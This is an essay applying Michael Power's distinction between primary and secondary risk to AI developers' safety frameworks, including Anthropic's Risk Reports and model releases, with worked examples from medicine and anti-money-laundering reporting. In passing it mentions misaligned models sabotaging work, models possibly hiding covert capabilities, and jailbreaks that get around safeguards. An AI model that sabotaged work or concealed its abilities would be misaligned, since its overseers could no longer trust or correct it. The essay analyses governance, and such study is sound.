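# Secondary Risk Management in AI Safety Frameworks

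## What AI safety frameworks contain, and the two kinds of risk they can serve

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Much of the text describes procedure, such as who tests a model, who writes up the results and who approves them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, specialists draft a periodic assessment of how dangerous the company's systems are, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that rest on it can go ahead.

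Their approval can lower the chance of a catastrophe, since either of them may find a safeguard too weak and hold a model back until engineers have fixed it. It can also protect Anthropic if a catastrophe happens anyway, because the company could show a court or a regulator that senior people had considered the danger beforehand and had reasons for accepting it. The same approval may serve both purposes, and an outsider can't tell from the signature which it serves.

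### Primary and secondary risk

The terms for these two jobs come from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, described a change in how auditors thought about risk. An auditor examines a company's accounts for the people who rely on them. "Audit risk" at first covered dangers in the client's business and in the audit itself, such as an unlucky sample. Later the profession began to include the danger to the auditor. In Power's terms, the primary risk is that the accounts are materially misstated, and the secondary risk is that the auditors themselves lose money or reputation.

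Some of an auditor's actions lower both risks. Spending another week counting stock in the warehouse makes the auditor less likely to miss a misstatement and less likely to be sued. Other actions protect only the auditor, such as adding a paragraph of disclaimers or dropping a client with suspicious books. Dropping the client leaves any misstatement in place, and the next auditor may not catch it.

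When this distinction is applied to AI, the primary risk is catastrophic harm caused by an AI system. The secondary risk is that the developer will face blame, lawsuits, penalties or lost reputation if something goes wrong. Both terms are neutral. Power thought it "completely rational" for a professional to guard against blame, but he worried about what happens when whole professions do it.

Power also raised an objection to his own distinction. A firm whose main asset is its reputation loses that asset when it fails the public, so for such a firm the two risks may be the same. AI developers partly fit this description, and a company known for caution would suffer badly if it caused a disaster. But a company cannot lose more than it has, and the harms these frameworks cover are far larger than that. Anthropic's policy, for instance, covers weapons whose consequences could match or exceed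 those of COVID-19. He added that the distinction holds in any case for individuals inside the firm, who may fear blame more than the firm does.

### Thresholds, documents and sign-offs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had one by March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) still counted twelve that December. The policies differ a good deal. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve it reviewed, conditions for halting a release in eight, and some arrangement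 for internal or outside oversight in ten.

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or further review. Companies derive thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could plausibly lead to disaster. In the ideal form that Stelling and colleagues describe, a threshold is an if-then rule. If a model reaches a measured level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level of strength, and if they cannot, the developer pauses. Actual frameworks are less strict. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, lists four thresholds and the company's plans for each.

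| Threshold | Ability in question | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the safeguards it activated in May 2025, which include filters on dangerous exchanges and security controls |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Standing in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
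| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Sabotage, by systems that people rely on heavily, that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports |
| Automated research and development | Replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment testing and outside review |

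Deciding whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds takes more than a test score. For example, "doubling the pace" means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the pace would then bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). Anthropic must estimate what the normal pace would have been without AI's help, then judge whether automation plausibly explains much of the difference.

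In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders can also disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. When the evidence is this inconclusive, an official worried about blame might declare a threshold crossed to be on the safe side, or avoid declaring it because of the duties that follow.

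The results go into two main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and reports how it did in tests. A Risk Report explains how much catastrophic risk Anthropic's models pose and why the company proceeded. Anthropic issued the first in February 2026, and its policy calls for a new one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each must describe the threats, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and disclose where practice departed from the previous report. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations and Claude's review of the argument.

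A sign-off is a named person's or body's formal approval of a risk assessment or a decision to proceed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on each Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust must also approve only when the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

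Compliance and safety can conflict even in small matters. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra days made the tests better. A compliance reviewer would record a breach, but someone worried about bioweapons might have welcomed the delay. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months.

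### One model from test to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that testers assessed its chemical and biological abilities partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, a level it labels CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, an ability that would have put it at CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2, so Anthropic put it in the same class.

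Anthropic found Opus 5.5 level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly ahead of it on automated research, and far from able to replace the company's own researchers. It saw no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic relied on its August Risk Report to assess the danger that the model might itself commit sabotage. In that report, it had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, raising it from "very low" after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

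Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological protections as the public versions of its strongest models. For cyberattacks, it temporarily chose a wider margin against jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get around a model's restrictions, while engineers worked on filters that were blocking too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before launch. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving deployment decisions based on such assessments.

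The filters and the written judgement affect the two risks differently. A filter that works makes a weapon harder to build even if nobody reads the system card, but it may also drive away customers whose harmless requests it blocks. The judgement that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 does not change the model. It serves as a record of diligence as soon as it is on file, but it lowers the primary risk only if a different judgement would have led to stronger protections and somebody was in a position to notice a mistake.

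Developers can restrict a model or release it in stages, as well as release it fully or withhold it. Anthropic offered its early September model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use with restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, for vetted users with looser restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages after it reached "Critical", the highest level, in the company's cybersecurity risk category. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that expert testers saw the model find unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working attacks on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, sets out the company's assessment. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement promised access to paying ChatGPT users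 over the following days. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the debate may therefore shift to whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows the same order, covering tests against the "High" and "Critical" levels first and safeguards second.

### Who reads the documents

Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with the rest of its regular staff. The board and the Trust also receive the report, outside reviewers may see a private version, and the public gets a redacted one. Regulators in the European Union and California now have a legal interest in frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also count investors, businesses that build on the models, and campaigners as readers. Investors have mattered more since Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. That same month, *AISN #86*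 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of their systems, so judges may become readers too.

Readers use these documents for different purposes. An employee may be looking for a reason to object, and an investor for the size of a possible loss. The August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. A scientist would read that as ordinary candour, while a lawyer might see a useful disclaimer. The tests behind the documents also serve more than one purpose. Anthropic says in its policy that it addresses additional legal requirements in separate documents, but it ran the risk evaluations of Opus 5.5 under both the voluntary policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework.

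The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has formed opposite impressions of these documents. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that many items have to be in OpenAI's system card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect. Including items for that reason is close to a definition of managing secondary risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, however, Mowshowitz admitted being wrong to doubt the value of such reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. Such disclosures are hard to explain as purely defensive, since they give critics and opposing lawyers material. They could still earn the company trust, though, and Mowshowitz's praise assumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst.

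A company's actions can be as ambiguous as its documents. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares jumped on the news. The delay may have lowered the primary risk, helped the company's reputation and pleased shareholders, but the rise in the share price is not evidence of why Amodei delayed the training.

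### What a procedure does

Judging a framework's procedures by their effects is more useful than judging them by the motives behind them. Motives are hard to establish even for one person, and the engineer who designs a test, the lawyer who edits the report and the executive who signs it may each have a different purpose. The same procedure can help manage primary risk, by changing the model, its safeguards or the timing of its release, and secondary risk, by giving the company evidence it can show afterwards.

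Evidence that a safety framework has an effect includes a postponed launch, a filter that engineers added after a test, or a reviewer's objection and the company's response to it. This evidence needs careful interpretation, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to count how many a sign-off has prevented. An unbroken run of approvals also does not prove that reviewers approve everything regardless of risk, since teams that expect close scrutiny may fix problems before they request approval.

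## Power's theory of why defensive risk management grows

In his 2004 lecture, Power tried to explain how people, each acting for good reasons, could make a society worse at handling danger. He thought the process usually began with a public failure and ended with experts no longer giving plain opinions.

### From a public failure to a disclaimer

After a disaster or scandal, governments and companies tend to add formal controls and reports. Power's classic example was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. When a British family doctor, Harold Shipman, was found to have murdered patients, attention moved to the systems for registering and monitoring doctors. After BSE, or "mad cow disease", it moved to the management of farms. Each time, a question about the danger became one about how to run an organisation. Power accepted that societies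 have little choice but to organise in the face of risk, though he worried that a control system can make people think someone is managing a danger when no one is.

Outsiders then begin to judge these controls. Internal controls are the checks a company runs on itself, such as requiring two signatures for a large payment. They used to be a private, low-status matter, but by 2004 a British document, the Turnbull report, had turned them into a model for running whole organisations. Sarbanes-Oxley required directors to evaluate their controls over financial reporting, and auditors to give an opinion on whether those controls worked. Some regulators had also begun to be more lenient with companies whose control systems looked good. Controls now had to impress outsiders as well as work, and it is hard to measure how well they work. Power noted that auditors, fearing lawsuits, had historically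 preferred to give opinions on a company's processes. Anthropic's outside compliance check has a similarly narrow focus on process.

An outsider can check a control only if it has left a record, so companies keep more and more records. Power thought the source of a rule makes very little difference, because statutes, voluntary codes and company manuals all encourage the same legalistic habits. Companies may also imagine legal dangers and build extra procedures against them. If he was right, people who work under a voluntary safety framework can become as defensive as those who work under a law.

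More detailed procedures give employees more ways to breach them, and employees start to worry about breaches instead of the danger. An employee who follows every step has a defence even if they miss a hazard, while one who skips a step to investigate a suspected hazard has none if it turns out to be imaginary. Staff also lose what accountants call materiality, the sense of which items are big enough to matter.

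Eventually, experts stop saying openly what they think. Power's most everyday example was the university reference. A lecturer who warns an employer about a weak student gains little and may face a complaint, so references had become bland. Employers had stopped relying on them and were hiring consultants to look into applicants. The British press expected new money-laundering rules to have a similar effect, with accountants and lawyers reporting clients to the authorities mainly to protect themselves. Power argued that people still have honest opinions under these conditions, but that those opinions go "underground" or are expressed in code, with disclaimers.

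Power thought each regulation was reasonable and each professional's self-defence was rational, but he called the result "profoundly damaging to professional cultures". No professional can sensibly be the first to stop. A lecturer who goes back to writing candid references takes on the whole risk of complaint, and employers still can't trust references from anyone else. Power doubted that changing liability law would have more than a small effect, because the habits had become part of how organisations worked. His remedies, such as more public tolerance of honest mistakes, needed many people to act together.

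Power also distinguished defensiveness from caution. The distinction matters a good deal for AI because a defensive company might build a dangerous system that a timid company might decline to build, as long as it documented every step.

### Reputation and the habit of keeping records

Much of the fear Power describes is about a company's reputation. He traced the modern form of this fear to 1995, when Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old North Sea oil installation, at sea. Calculations had shown this to be the least harmful option for the environment, but Shell had not explained that to the public. Campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money.

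Managers learned from the collapse of the accountancy firm Andersen that a few employees could bring down an entire organisation. If small events can cause ruinous losses, a manager who wants to protect the firm's reputation has to watch everything, which explains the "everything" in the title of Power's lecture.

Outside evaluators add to the pressure. In *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (2009), Power, Scheytt and colleagues used English universities to argue that bodies which evaluate and rank organisations create a new reputational risk. The universities changed their practices in response to the rankings. Researchers such as Stelling and colleagues now evaluate AI developers' frameworks in a similar way. A developer can earn a better score by strengthening its safeguards or by describing them more fully, and describing them usually takes less work.

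People who dislike a reporting requirement often end up extending it, and fear of blame does not explain why. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, looked for the answer in the audit trail, the chain of records that lets a checker trace a published figure back to the event behind it. He told the story of a university researcher who receives an email from a chief executive thanking her for work that helped his company. At first she is privately proud of it. Then her university has to report on the "impact" of its research, and her dean presses her to use the email as evidence. She thinks the exercise is crude, but her case study gets the top mark, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues ask her for advice. Soon she seeks out such emails without being pressed, teaches others to do the same, and treats the emails as facts about how good her research is.

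Power expected people to move through these stages faster when they produce records often, and faster still when they fear blame. Frightened employees hardly resist, and they keep more detailed records than anyone has asked for, as companies and their advisers did after Sarbanes-Oxley. Risk and compliance departments also encourage this, because the reporting systems they build give them standing inside the organisation.

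The same paper is less critical of paperwork than the 2004 lecture. When airline pilots complete a checklist before take-off, they leave a record for auditors and also help keep the aircraft safe. They seldom resist changes to these lists, because pilots normally design them and the lists fit how they already work. Power also granted that a value such as good internal control may get no attention until somebody starts to record it. Even the box-ticking that followed Sarbanes-Oxley eventually made companies' controls more visible. Power had made a similar point in *The everyday life of risk management* about risk maps, the charts on which managers plot risks. These maps can help departments commit to a project together, or they can distract them and shift their attention to compliance.

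Paperwork is therefore most likely to help when the people closest to the danger use it in their own work. For example, an engineer might read a safety filter's log every morning to see which attacks got through. The log does little to stop attacks if its only reader is an auditor who checks once a year that it exists.

### How secondary risk spreads through regulation

Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) reached a similar view by studying regulators. *A theory of risk colonisation* distinguishes "societal" risks, such as threats to health or the environment, from "institutional" risks to the organisations that regulate them. These terms correspond closely to primary and secondary risk, but the paper also adds a feedback loop.

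Henry Rothstein described the loop in *Colonised by Risk*, a short article for an LSE magazine (2006). Every system of control fails sometimes, because knowledge is uncertain, money is short and some people disobey. Under weak oversight these failures can pass unnoticed for years, as happened in the early 1990s when British officials failed to enforce the BSE controls in abattoirs. Tighter oversight forces regulators to record failures, anticipate new ones and define new categories of failure. Regulators could be blamed for any of these failures, so better oversight of the primary risk creates secondary risk.

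Regulators can protect themselves by describing their work in terms of probability. Rothstein took this idea from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that calling something a risk admits in advance that it may go wrong, which makes the failure more acceptable when it comes. That gives officials a reason to apply the language of risk to matters that people used to discuss in other ways, such as child welfare or the supervision of offenders on probation, and risk has then "colonised" the subject. But Rothstein pointed out that having called a danger small does little to protect an official once the disaster happens.

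AI developers also use this language. A developer that calls the chance of a catastrophe low in a Risk Report may be giving its honest estimate, and it has also put on record that it never promised safety.

Rothstein thought the loop could sometimes help, because fear of criticism may lead regulators to make sounder decisions. It does harm when they trade the public's safety for their own without anyone noticing. Regulators can also misjudge what threatens them, so a defensive measure may not even protect the people who adopt it. Some British councils took down hanging flower baskets although the baskets had caused no accidents, and caesarean births rose even though legal claims against the health service had fallen.

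### How far the theory reaches

In *The audit society – second thoughts* (2000), Power conceded that many of his claims about the growth of auditing needed more empirical support. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he picked out three of his critics' complaints: he had written mostly about Britain, he had not explained the mechanism by which auditing spreads, and he had tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. Studying only organisations where paperwork has swollen can't show how often it stays modest or does good. Power offered his work on audit trails as an answer. That work supplies a mechanism, but only a fairer choice of cases can show how common the effect is. Rothstein added that his theory assumes tight systems in which people record and explain every gap, while real oversight is looser and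 patchier.

AI researchers have cited Power only in passing, and a search found no work that applies his distinction directly to developers' safety frameworks. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) borrows his description of auditing as "making things auditable", in which people reshape an organisation so that somebody can check it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cite him when listing incentives that lead to disasters, including the incentive to carry out risk management as an end in itself. Their support for the argument here would be limited, since they reject talk of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from the failures of real systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* contains the related complaint that AI risk management has become "increasingly unmoored" from protecting the public.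 Applying Power's theory to safety frameworks is therefore an original inference, and it needs support from evidence about AI companies.

Power's theory fits AI developers imperfectly. His sequence starts with a failure, but AI developers began adopting frameworks before any catastrophe. Power was also writing largely about auditors, regulators and others who guard the public against dangers that somebody else creates, whereas an AI developer creates the danger it is supposed to control. The later steps in the sequence seem to fit better. Anthropic now publishes the kind of assessments that companies once kept private, and on Power's account, a new one every few months is frequent enough for a habit to form.

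### When a good name is the main asset

Power himself objects that primary and secondary risks may coincide in a company that depends on its reputation, and this objection has some force for AI developers. Businesses will not give their data to a developer they distrust, and shareholders who could lose everything in a catastrophe have selfish reasons to pay for safeguards that work. When the two risks coincide, it makes little difference whether managers are trying to protect the public or themselves.

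A small model helps to show how far this reasoning goes. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, *H* the loss to society if it happens, and *B* the loss to the company. A control that makes the catastrophe less likely is worth

(fall in *p*) × *B* to the company, and

(fall in *p*) × *H* to society.

Paperwork that reduces the harm a catastrophe would do to the company, perhaps by persuading a court that its managers took care, is worth *p* × (fall in *B*) to the company. It is worth nothing to society if it leaves the catastrophe as likely and as severe as before.

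Suppose that *p* is 0.001, *B* is $100 billion and *H* is $10 trillion. A control that halves *p* lowers it by 0.0005, which is worth $50 million a year to the company (0.0005 × $100 billion) and $5 billion a year to society (0.0005 × $10 trillion). Paperwork that cuts *B* by a fifth saves the company $20 billion if the event occurs, which is worth $20 million a year (0.001 × $20 billion).

| Measure | Yearly worth to the company | Yearly worth to society |
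|---|---|---|
| A control that halves *p* | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Paperwork that cuts *B* by a fifth | $20 million | Nothing |
| The same control, once the paperwork is in place | $40 million | $5 billion |

The objection is right that the company wants the catastrophe to be less likely and would pay more for the control than for the paperwork. But the company counts only one dollar in every hundred that society stands to lose, so if the control cost $1 billion a year, the company would refuse to buy it even though society would get back five times the cost.

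The last row of the table shows how paperwork can displace a real safeguard. With the paperwork in place, the company has only $80 billion to lose, so halving *p* is worth $40 million to it instead of $50 million. Suppose the control costs $45 million a year and the paperwork $5 million. The control alone leaves the company $5 million better off, both together $10 million, and the paperwork alone $15 million. A company that cared only about its own losses would buy the paperwork and skip the control. Society's expected loss would then stay at $10 billion a year instead of falling to $5 billion.

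With these numbers, however, the paperwork changes the company's decision only for controls that cost between $40 million and $50 million. The company would buy a less expensive control anyway, and it would refuse a more expensive one even without the paperwork. Society would gain from any control that cost less than $5 billion, so most of the problem comes from the gap between *B* and *H*, and criticism of the paperwork alone addresses the smaller part. That could change if the paperwork were very effective. If it removed nine tenths of *B*, the control would be worth just $5 million to the company.

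*B* falls so far short of *H* because a company's losses are capped. In an ordinary accident the two rise together, since a worse accident brings larger claims and drives away more customers. Once the claims exceed everything the company owns, it goes bankrupt. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors generally can't take their other assets, so *B* stays flat however much worse the disaster gets. A company worth $100 billion has every reason to take a $100 billion disaster seriously, but it would bear only a tenth of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster and a hundredth of the harm from a $10 trillion one. The gap between primary and secondary risk is therefore widest for the catastrophic harms that safety frameworks are meant to address.

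For small harms, however, *B* can be larger than *H*. As Shell found, a company can lose a great deal of money over something that does the public little or no damage. In such cases, the company may spend more on prevention than the public would want.

People in real companies may also care about *H* for its own sake. In the worst catastrophes, they and their families would be among the victims. If managers gave society's loss even one hundredth of the weight they gave the company's own, the control would be worth $100 million to them instead of $50 million, and the paperwork would reduce that only to $90 million. Sincere concern for the public can therefore give managers a stronger reason to adopt the control than fear for the company's reputation does, if that concern survives pressure from shareholders and competitors.

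Personal fear works against this, and it was Power's reason for keeping the distinction even in such firms. An executive has a career to lose, which is far less than the company has to lose. A signed record of having followed the procedure might save most of that career even if the company failed, so the paperwork may be worth more to the executive than the control.

Another omission from the model is that a record can also raise *B*. A memo in which an engineer calls a safeguard inadequate would help an opposing lawyer. A purely defensive company would therefore want many documents with very little candour in them, much like the references Power complained about.

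### Telling the two purposes apart

Outsiders cannot observe *p* or *B* directly, but a company trying to lower *p* should behave differently from one trying to lower *B*.

A safety test can lower *p* only if some result would change what the company does. In the model, a test with a one-in-ten chance of exposing a flaw, where the repair would halve *p*, is worth $5 million to the company and $500 million to society, a tenth as much as the control itself. If the company would ignore the flaw, the test is worth nothing to society. Outsiders can ask whether the developer wrote down before the test which results would delay a release, and whether any result has ever delayed one. A rule written after the test is weaker evidence, because its author already knew which answer would be convenient.

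Whether a company later checks its forecasts also helps show whether it wants to control a danger or to have a defence. Controlling the danger requires learning where the estimates were wrong, whereas a defence requires only that they looked reasonable at the time, and a later check can only embarrass a company that wants one. Going years without a catastrophe is no substitute for checking. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the company has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the true chance is ten times higher, it still has about a 90% chance, so a decade without a catastrophe would barely help to distinguish the two. Forecasters have to be tested on smaller matters that resolve sooner, such as how long a filter will withstand expert attackers or what the next model will be able to do. Anthropic gave a modest sign of such checking when it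 raised its misalignment rating in August, because it revised a published judgement in the uncomfortable direction.

An executive who has heard a warning can no longer plead ignorance, so executives who want to avoid blame have a reason to avoid bad news, even when it could help prevent a disaster. Kroll and colleagues list cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster that they find widely in the technology industry. In a healthy company, the person who decides hears a junior tester's doubt in something close to the tester's own words, while in a defensive company people at each level soften it until it is a sentence in a list of limitations. Following one warning to see who received it and what that person did is a more informative way to tell which sort of company it is than counting complaints, because a rise in reported problems may mean that the systems have become worse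 or that employees have become less afraid to speak.

The last sign is where the effort goes. Rothstein suggested in his LSE article that regulators may attend to some problems because they dread a front-page exposé, while others fade because the public isn't interested. The model gives the same result for companies. Suppose an embarrassing failure, such as a chatbot insulting a celebrity, has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year and would cost society $10 million and the company $2 billion in lost business. Halving that chance is worth $100 million a year to the company, twice as much as halving the chance of the catastrophe. To society it is worth $500,000, a ten-thousandth of the value of halving the chance of the catastrophe. A company that considered only its own losses would assign its best engineers to preventing the insults. Outsiders rarely see the budget, and a developer may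 have good reasons to fix common faults first, since it can learn from them quickly. But if its staff, computing power and senior attention kept going to whatever had last been in the newspapers, while work on rarer and larger dangers waited, that would be hard to explain as an effort to lower the primary risk.

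## Evidence from medicine, banking, accounting and aviation

Critics faulted Power for choosing cases in which paperwork had already grown. Researchers in older industries have since measured defensive behaviour directly, and some could also count the deaths, crimes or injuries that accompanied it.

### Patients who cannot sue

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. This is hard to measure because almost every patient can sue, and hospital records don't show whether a doctor ordered a scan out of concern for the patient, fear of a lawsuit or both.

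Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but retirees and family members can, even when they see the same doctors there.

| Patient | At a military hospital | At a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
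| Retired, or a family member | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber measured how much less care soldiers received in military hospitals than in civilian ones, then subtracted the corresponding difference for patients who could sue in both. This removes the effect of anything that makes military hospitals different for all patients, and of anything that makes soldiers different in both kinds of hospital, such as being younger and fitter than retirees. The remaining difference is mainly the effect of the doctor's immunity from lawsuits.

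How ill patients are might still affect which hospital they choose, so the researchers used the closure of 15 base hospitals. Among people who lived within 40 miles of a base hospital, a closure cut the chance of receiving inpatient care at any military hospital by 23%. Many soldiers therefore gained the right to sue through no choice of their own. Frakes and Gruber report in their online appendix that after the closures, soldiers in the affected areas received about 3% to 4% more intensive treatment relative to other patients.

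NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) used data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less care in total and 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients had more deaths or readmissions, but they did not consider that result conclusive.

So doctors do respond to secondary risk, mostly by looking for more problems, but the effect is much smaller than some people had claimed. LaPointe, in *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%*, reports that a former US health secretary had put defensive medicine at as much as 26% of medical spending. The military figure may not hold elsewhere, since military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, and a doctor who earns a fee for each test has another reason to order it. The figure also covers only the fear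 of lawsuits, and military doctors can still worry about what their superiors and colleagues think.

Doctors also overestimate their own legal risk, and their worry rarely corresponds to how strict their state's law is, according to Katz's review *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Changing the law may therefore change behaviour less than lawmakers expect. Frakes and Gruber also warned about a popular remedy, protecting doctors from lawsuits if they follow official guidelines. If the guidelines describe what most doctors do now, they include the defensive tests, and doctors who had been ordering fewer may start ordering more.

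### Why banks report harmless customers

Power noted in 2004 that the British press had expected money-laundering rules to produce defensive reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) worked out how this could happen and what harm it would do. He studied the American system, in which banks send the authorities a "suspicious activity report" on any transaction that looks wrong to them. Regulators can fine a bank for missing a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but they do not fine it for reporting an innocent one.

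In the model, a bank that screens its transfers sees warning signs in some of them, but never knows for certain which are criminal. Its reports are too short to convey how suspicious the bank is, so investigators learn only whether it reported a transfer. They then put more work into the transfers that are more likely to be criminal.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of a higher fine. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are money laundering, and its staff correctly judge 90% of both the laundering and the legitimate transfers. They will see warning signs in 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. A transfer with warning signs has an 8.3% chance of being laundering (90 out of 1,080), compared with about 0.11% for one without them (10 out of 8,920).

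If the bank reports only the 1,080 transfers, investigators can focus on those. If their work gives them a 74% chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transfer and a 1% chance for any other, they will prosecute about 67 of the 100 launderers.

Now take a transfer without warning signs. Reporting it would cost the bank $50 in staff time. Keeping quiet costs it, on average,

(chance the transfer is criminal) × (chance investigators find out) × (fine).

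This comes to about $11 with a fine of $1 million, so the bank doesn't file a report. Raising the fine to $5 million brings it to about $56, and the bank files one. The same calculation applies to all 8,920 transfers without warning signs, so the bank ends up reporting every transfer.

The investigators are now no better informed than if they had received no reports. Each report has a 1% chance of pointing to a criminal, so it justifies much less work. In the model, the investigators' chance of uncovering the truth falls to about 9%, and so does the share of launderers they prosecute.

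| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Launderers prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not screen or report | 9 |
| $1 million | Reports the 1,080 transfers with warning signs | 67 |
| $5 million | Reports all 10,000 | 9 |

Takáts concluded that regulators should lower the fines or charge banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the cost of a report to $100. The bank would then stop reporting transfers without warning signs, even under the $5 million fine. It would still report those with warning signs, because failing to report one would cost it more than $4,000 on average. Takáts also concluded that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators would already be working harder, so a bank would be more likely to be caught and would face more pressure to report.

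American figures from the time fit the model. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, the agency that receives the reports complained that institutions increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

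This is weaker evidence than the military experiment. Takáts used national trends without a comparison group, and prosecutions might have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities. He also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant. The agency's complaint is more direct evidence that banks were filing defensively, but it does not show how much information investigators lost.

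Better data from Italy suggest the opposite. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after official inspections, using confidential records of the number of reports and the quality of each one. Inspected banks reported more, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts, whose model also predicts that more pressure improves results up to a point, but it means that a rise in reporting is not enough to show that people are crying wolf. Inspecting how a bank makes its judgements may also have a different effect from fining it for the cases it gets wrong.

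### Why companies keep quiet about themselves

Banks file these reports about their customers, whereas section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to assess their own controls in a yearly report. Investors are supposed to learn of a weakness before it leads to false accounts.

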